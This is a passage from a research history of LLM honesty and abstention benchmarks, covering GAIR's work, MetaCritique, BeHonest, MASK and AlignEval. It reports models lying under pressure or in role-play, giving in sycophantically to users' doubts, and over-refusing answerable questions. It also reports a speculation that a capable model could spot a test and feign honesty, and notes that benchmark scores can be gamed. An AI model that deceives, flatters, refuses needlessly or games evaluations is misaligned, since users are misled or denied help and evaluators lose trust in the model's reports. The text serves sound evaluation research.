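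On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the share of questions the model declined rose from 54% to 80%, and its accuracy fell from 10.4% to 4.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which was likely because their training data covered a single narrow skill and its refusals referred to the model's limited ability to calculate. GAIR's models had the opposite problem on MMLU, where they declined almost no questions. These results suggest that this kind of fine-tuning carries over to questions that resemble the training data but has unpredictable effects on others.

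Xu and colleagues' alternative is reinforcement learning with a reward model that ranks a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. On GSM8K, the resulting chat model declined 43% of questions and got 17.0% right. On arithmetic, though, plain fine-tuning scored higher overall, 61.2 to 56.5. On TriviaQA, compared with the original model without a system prompt, the new method raised the share of attempted answers that were correct from 60.2% to 73.5% but lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 58.9% to 50.1%.

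The same researchers argue that honesty is a poor basis for choosing between models, because each model faces a different mix of known and unknown questions. A weak model that declines at the right moments can be more honest than a strong one and much less useful. They propose a reliability score instead:

reliability = a × T + (1 − a) × A,

where a is the share of questions the model attempts, T the share it either gets right or declines, and A the share it gets right. In the worked example, training changes A from 70% to 62% and T from 70% to 87%, while a falls from 100% to 75%. Reliability rises from 70% to 80.8%, so both measures count the training as a success. The objection is sound for rankings, but GAIR designed its scores to show what training does to one model, and for that purpose the different mixes do not matter.

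### Abstention after 2023

The 2024 survey draws on GAIR's definition and several others to define honesty as two abilities. Self-knowledge is recognizing what one knows and does not know, and self-expression is conveying that knowledge faithfully. GAIR's prudence score measures part of self-knowledge. The survey lists GAIR's method with two others that also sample several answers and compare their accuracy with a threshold, and it notes that nearly all this research uses questions with short answers. It also describes an unsettled dispute over whether honesty means matching the facts or matching the model's own beliefs. GAIR's work combines the two views, since it defined honesty by what the model knows and then measured it against the facts.

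Researchers now usually call declining to answer "abstention", and models still struggle with it despite general progress. When Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, it got half of their multiplication problems wrong and declined none. *Twin Worlds* (2026) reports that even large models often fail to abstain when they should, and it groups the remedies into fine-tuning, uncertainty estimates and agreement among several models. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found that training a model to reason at length before it answers can make it worse at abstaining. They tested this with AbstentionBench, a collection of many kinds of unanswerable question. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about things that do not exist, cites newer work that agrees.

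Some evaluators now penalize wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson, William Keating, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. Its main score, which ranges from −100 to 100, adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives zero for refusals. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become too easy.

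The test also has a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. This is close to one minus GAIR's prudence score, but without the comparison to an earlier model. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in early November 2026, at 4%. Knowing more facts evidently does not make a model more willing to admit when it doesn't know something. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, but Artificial Analysis (2026) had put its hallucination rate at 72.6% in September, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5.

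A low rate can also come from excessive caution. Argon was not among the top three on the main score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. The published figures don't show whether it lacked the other answers or declined some that it could have given. Finding out would require a measure like GAIR's over-conservativeness score, which uses a second set of answers from a version of the model that has not learned to decline.

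## From 2024: checking the critiques and testing for deception

Auto-J's main advantage over an ordinary reward model was that it wrote critiques, but in its 2023 tests, graders only picked the better of two critiques. Nobody had checked the individual statements in them. In January 2024, *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for doing so, called MetaCritique. Sun and Li had also led the work on Auto-J. In June 2024 the lab released BeHonest, a benchmark that tests models for deception and inconsistency as well as for admitting ignorance.

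### Scoring a critique

An example in the Auto-J paper shows why the statements in a critique need checking. A user asks for the best way to grill salmon. The answer recommends medium-high heat and 5–7 minutes on the first side, until the fish flakes easily with a fork, then 3–4 minutes on the other. Auto-J's critique lists a lack of "specific temperatures or cooking times" as a main shortcoming, then quotes both cooking times. It also criticizes the answer for lacking detail on how to tell when the fish is cooked, without mentioning the fork test. These objections are this report's, as Li and colleagues present the critique as a good one.

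MetaCritique has three steps, all of which use GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review.
2. It splits the critique being tested and the reference critique into atomic information units, the smallest statements that make sense by themselves and can be checked. FacTool splits text into claims in much the same way. The complaint about the salmon recipe would become two units. The one about temperatures is defensible, and the one about cooking times is false.
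3. It decides whether each unit of the tested critique is factual, and whether the tested critique states or implies each unit of the reference critique. It writes out its reasoning before each decision.

The decisions give three scores:

precision = factual units in the critique / all units in the critique

recall = reference units the critique covers / all reference units

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

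Suppose a critique has six units, five of them factual, and covers four of the eight units in the reference. Its precision is 0.83, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 score is 0.625. F1 is closer to the lower of the two scores than their average is, so a critic can't get a high F1 by making one safe remark or by listing every fault an answer might have.

The method gives every unit the same weight, which can hide a serious mistake. In the paper's worked example, a model has to decide which of two men is injured and in bed, and it picks the wrong one. A critique by the chat model Vicuna-33B calls the answer correct, but five of the critique's seven units still count as factual, for a precision of 0.71. Its recall is 2/5, which gives an F1 score of 20/39, or about 0.51. The paper prints 10/39, apparently by mistake.

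### Do the scores mean anything?

Sun and colleagues tested MetaCritique on 100 questions with flawed answers. The questions came from 16 public datasets and covered question answering, reasoning, summarization and entailment (whether one statement follows from another). The group left out tasks such as code generation, where a critic needs tools to find the errors. Each answer had one critique by a person and two by language models. Two postgraduate students labelled the units and a third reviewed their work.

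GPT-4's decisions matched these labels on 85% to 89% of units, depending on the task and who wrote the critique. Another student, who labelled a random 100 units, matched them 85% to 90% of the time. The best open models reached 72% to 80%. GPT-4 did worse when it had to write the reference answer and check a unit in one step. On critiques by language models, its accuracy at spotting false units fell from 88.0% to 81.5%.

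The researchers also calculated F1 scores from the students' labels and compared them with MetaCritique's. The rank correlation was 0.84 for critiques by people and 0.90 for critiques by models. When GPT-4 instead rated each critique from 1 to 7, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.38. This comparison favors MetaCritique, because the students' scores used the same formula, units and references. It shows that GPT-4 can replace the human labellers within the method, but not that F1 captures what makes a critique useful.

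A test of revisions gives better evidence of usefulness. GPT-4 revised each answer twice, once with each of the two model-written critiques. People and GPT-4 then separately chose the better revision, and both tended to prefer the one based on the critique with the higher F1 score. Precision or recall alone predicted their choices less well.

The main objection is that GPT-4 wrote the references, so recall measures how closely a critic resembles GPT-4. Sun and colleagues had two postgraduates, who could look things up online, rate GPT-4's work from 1 to 7. The reference answers averaged 6.51 and the reference critiques 6.56, so bad references are unlikely to distort the scores much. But an excellent reference critique can still omit a valid point, and a critic that raises that point gets no credit in recall. The students' labels can't correct for this because the students relied on the same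 references. Sun and colleagues concede that recall is unsuitable for creative tasks, where good critics may suggest quite different things.

The group then used MetaCritique to rank several critics:

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 76.4% | 70.7% | 71.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8% | 64.3% | 68.7% |
| UltraCM | 73.6% | 66.8% | 67.8% |
| People | 83.2% | 60.7% | 64.0% |
| SelFee | 69.6% | 51.1% | 54.2% |

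Auto-J came first because it covered the most reference units, but almost a quarter of its own statements were false. The other two open models, UltraCM and SelFee, were even less accurate. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers of open critique models should pay more attention to factual errors. Auto-J's recall may also be partly due to its training on GPT-4's critiques, which would have taught it to raise the same points as GPT-4. People scored low on recall partly because their critiques were short, averaging 3.3 units compared with 7.0 for the references.

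### BeHonest: from ignorance to deception

BeHonest covers lying, which the honesty paper had set aside. Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BEHONEST*, wrote prompts that give a model a reason to deceive. Yuqing Yang, the honesty paper's lead author, was one of the main contributors. The benchmark divides honesty into three parts and tests them in ten scenarios:

| Part | Scenario | Score |
|---|---|---|
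| Self-knowledge | Questions nobody can answer, such as whether alien life exists | Share the model declines |
| Self-knowledge | Questions with established answers | Share of known questions it answers correctly, and share of all questions where it answers a known one correctly or declines an unknown one |
| Non-deceptiveness | A user claims an identity, such as mathematician, and states a view | How often the model changes its position to agree |
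| Non-deceptiveness | A user states a preference for one option | How often the model changes its position to agree |
| Non-deceptiveness | Four stories about a burglary in which a lie would serve some purpose | Share of lies |
| Non-deceptiveness | The party game Werewolf, with the model as a werewolf | Share of replies in which it pretends not to be one |
| Consistency | The same questions in five layouts | Gap between the best and worst accuracy |
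| Consistency | Worked examples in which the right answer is always (A) | Share of accuracy lost |
| Consistency | A question about whether the model's own earlier answer is reasonable | Share of answers it endorses |
| Consistency | A user doubts the model's answer and suggests a wrong one | Share of answers it keeps |

Chern and colleagues tested GPT-4o, ChatGPT and seven open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. The models correctly answered 88% to 96% of the questions they knew, but declined only 22% to 50% of the unanswerable ones. ChatGPT had the lowest refusal rate and Mistral 7B, one of the smallest models, had the highest.

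In their 2024 survey of honesty research, Li and colleagues group BeHonest with benchmarks that use the same known and unknown questions for every model. They warn that such benchmarks may count a question as known when a particular model never learned the answer. The warning applies only partly to BeHonest, because its second scenario estimates what each model knows by sampling its answers several times, much as the honesty paper did.

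The burglary stories had the clearest results. In two of them, the model can protect a valuable object by misleading the burglar, and GPT-4o lied every time. In another, the burglar wants help misleading the police. GPT-4o and ChatGPT never lied there, but the seven open models lied 62% to 100% of the time. The two OpenAI models would therefore deceive, but whether they did apparently depended on the purpose.

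Some of the low rates of lying reflect a lack of skill. Llama 2-Chat 13B lied in only 30% of its replies to one of the burglary stories, but some of the replies not counted as lies announced a plan to mislead the burglar. In Werewolf, it hid its role only 7% of the time, compared with 97% for GPT-4o, because it kept saying that it was a werewolf. These failures helped give it the best overall score for non-deceptiveness, so a model's score can fall simply because it gets better at the game.

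Bluffing in Werewolf may also not be dishonest, since the rules require it. Chern and colleagues recognize that some lies have good results and leave the balance between honesty and helpfulness to later work. Their tests show that models will deceive when a task calls for it, which is compatible with the view in the honesty paper that models seldom lied without being prompted to.

GPT-4o did best overall on consistency. When every worked example had (A) as its answer, GPT-4o lost 8% of its accuracy and Llama 2-Chat 7B lost 82%. Having the models reason step by step reduced the losses to 3% and 50%. Llama 3 70B endorsed its own earlier answers 94% of the time, more than any other model. But when a user expressed doubt, it kept only 34% of its answers, the lowest share. Both results could come from a habit of agreeing with whatever the user suggests. Chern and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistency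 may come from inability rather than dishonesty, and that their scores do not separate the two.

### Separating lies from mistakes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. The paper lists BeHonest among tests with fictional or game-like scenarios that "do not directly measure lying". The researchers also object that many supposed honesty tests measure accuracy, so a model can appear more honest just because it knows more.

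Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The researchers give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false statement would serve some goal. Separately, they ask about the fact in neutral terms three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A judge model then extracts the claim from each response so that a program can compare the claims.

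A model that gives the rate as 11.4% when asked neutrally but writes 4% in a press release has lied, while one that gives 9% both times is honest but inaccurate. The honesty paper's method could not tell these two cases apart.

MASK's honesty score is one minus the share of examples on which the model lies. Among the models Ren and colleagues tested, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

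Ren and colleagues compared the method's labels with hand labels on a sample of 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had told the truth, and its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time. Instructing the models to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 for Llama 2 13B, but did not stop them from lying.

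Contributors wrote *MASK*'s prompts adversarially against seven existing models, according to the Scale Labs page that hosts the leaderboard. The lie rates therefore don't show how often models lie in everyday use. In most categories, 15% to 25% of the prompts openly ask for a position that contradicts the model's beliefs, and in the disinformation category about half do. This means MASK partly measures obedience, as the burglary stories do.

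Scores have since risen a great deal, and the top models on the leaderboard now reach about 96%. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82.1%. The forum post *smarter models lie less* argues that more capable models now do better on MASK, contrary to the original finding, and that the benchmark is nearly saturated. It also suggests that a sufficiently capable model might recognise the fictional scenarios and pretend to be honest.

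A model could score 96% while giving a plainly honest answer only 60% to 70% of the time, because neither evasive answers nor cases in which the model has no consistent belief count as lies. According to Scale Labs, these two categories together make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses.

Newer models are not always more honest. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports MASK scores of 95.4% for that model and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic describes the later Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its recent models. It more often follows developers' instructions to make claims it knows to be false.

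MASK counts only false statements as lies, so a model could praise a supplement for having undergone a clinical trial, omit that the trial failed, and not be counted as lying. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, reviewed 50 benchmarks related to deception and found that all test for false statements, but only 18% test for omissions and three touch on statements that are true but misleading. Researchers have also begun to test agents. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which cites BeHonest, introduces a benchmark for tool-using models that first verifies that the model knows the truth.

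### Judging as a test of the model

In November 2025, Pengfei Liu returned to research on judge models in a paper with Yixin Liu and Arman Cohan of Yale University. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* examines whether models that write better answers are also better judges. The researchers ranked 15 models in two ways, with GPT-4o as the standard for both. One ranking was based on GPT-4o's comparisons of each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The other was based on how well each model's verdicts on pairs of answers agreed with GPT-4o's.

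The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult and mostly technical requests, and 0.84 on the more open-ended requests of AlpacaEval. These figures exclude every pair on which GPT-4o's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped, which was about half of the pairs or more. With those pairs included, the correlations fall to 0.79 and 0.74.

Liu and colleagues used this finding to build AlignEval, a benchmark of 2,671 pairs of answers with stored verdicts. It tests a new model by having it judge the pairs. This avoids paying for a commercial model to grade the new model's own answers, which costs about $20 per model on Arena-Hard in its standard form.

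AlignEval's ranking of 23 models had a correlation of 0.86 with the human votes in Chatbot Arena when GPT-4o supplied the verdicts, and 0.89 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Combining either version with IFEval, a set of instructions whose results a program can check, raised the correlation to 0.95. But IFEval alone reached 0.92, so AlignEval added only 0.03. Each version also seemed to favor models from the company whose model supplied the verdicts. The version with Claude's verdicts ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, and the one with GPT-4o's ranked an earlier GPT-4o second.

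The researchers warn that a developer could raise a model's AlignEval score by fine-tuning it as a judge, without improving its answers. GAIR had made Auto-J by fine-tuning a model as a judge. AlignEval therefore works best for developers who want to measure their own models and have no reason to cheat.

The paper lists Jiao Tong as Liu's only affiliation. By then, GAIR's own publications had turned towards reasoning and agents, and the evaluation piece Liu's team published in January 2026 was also about agents.
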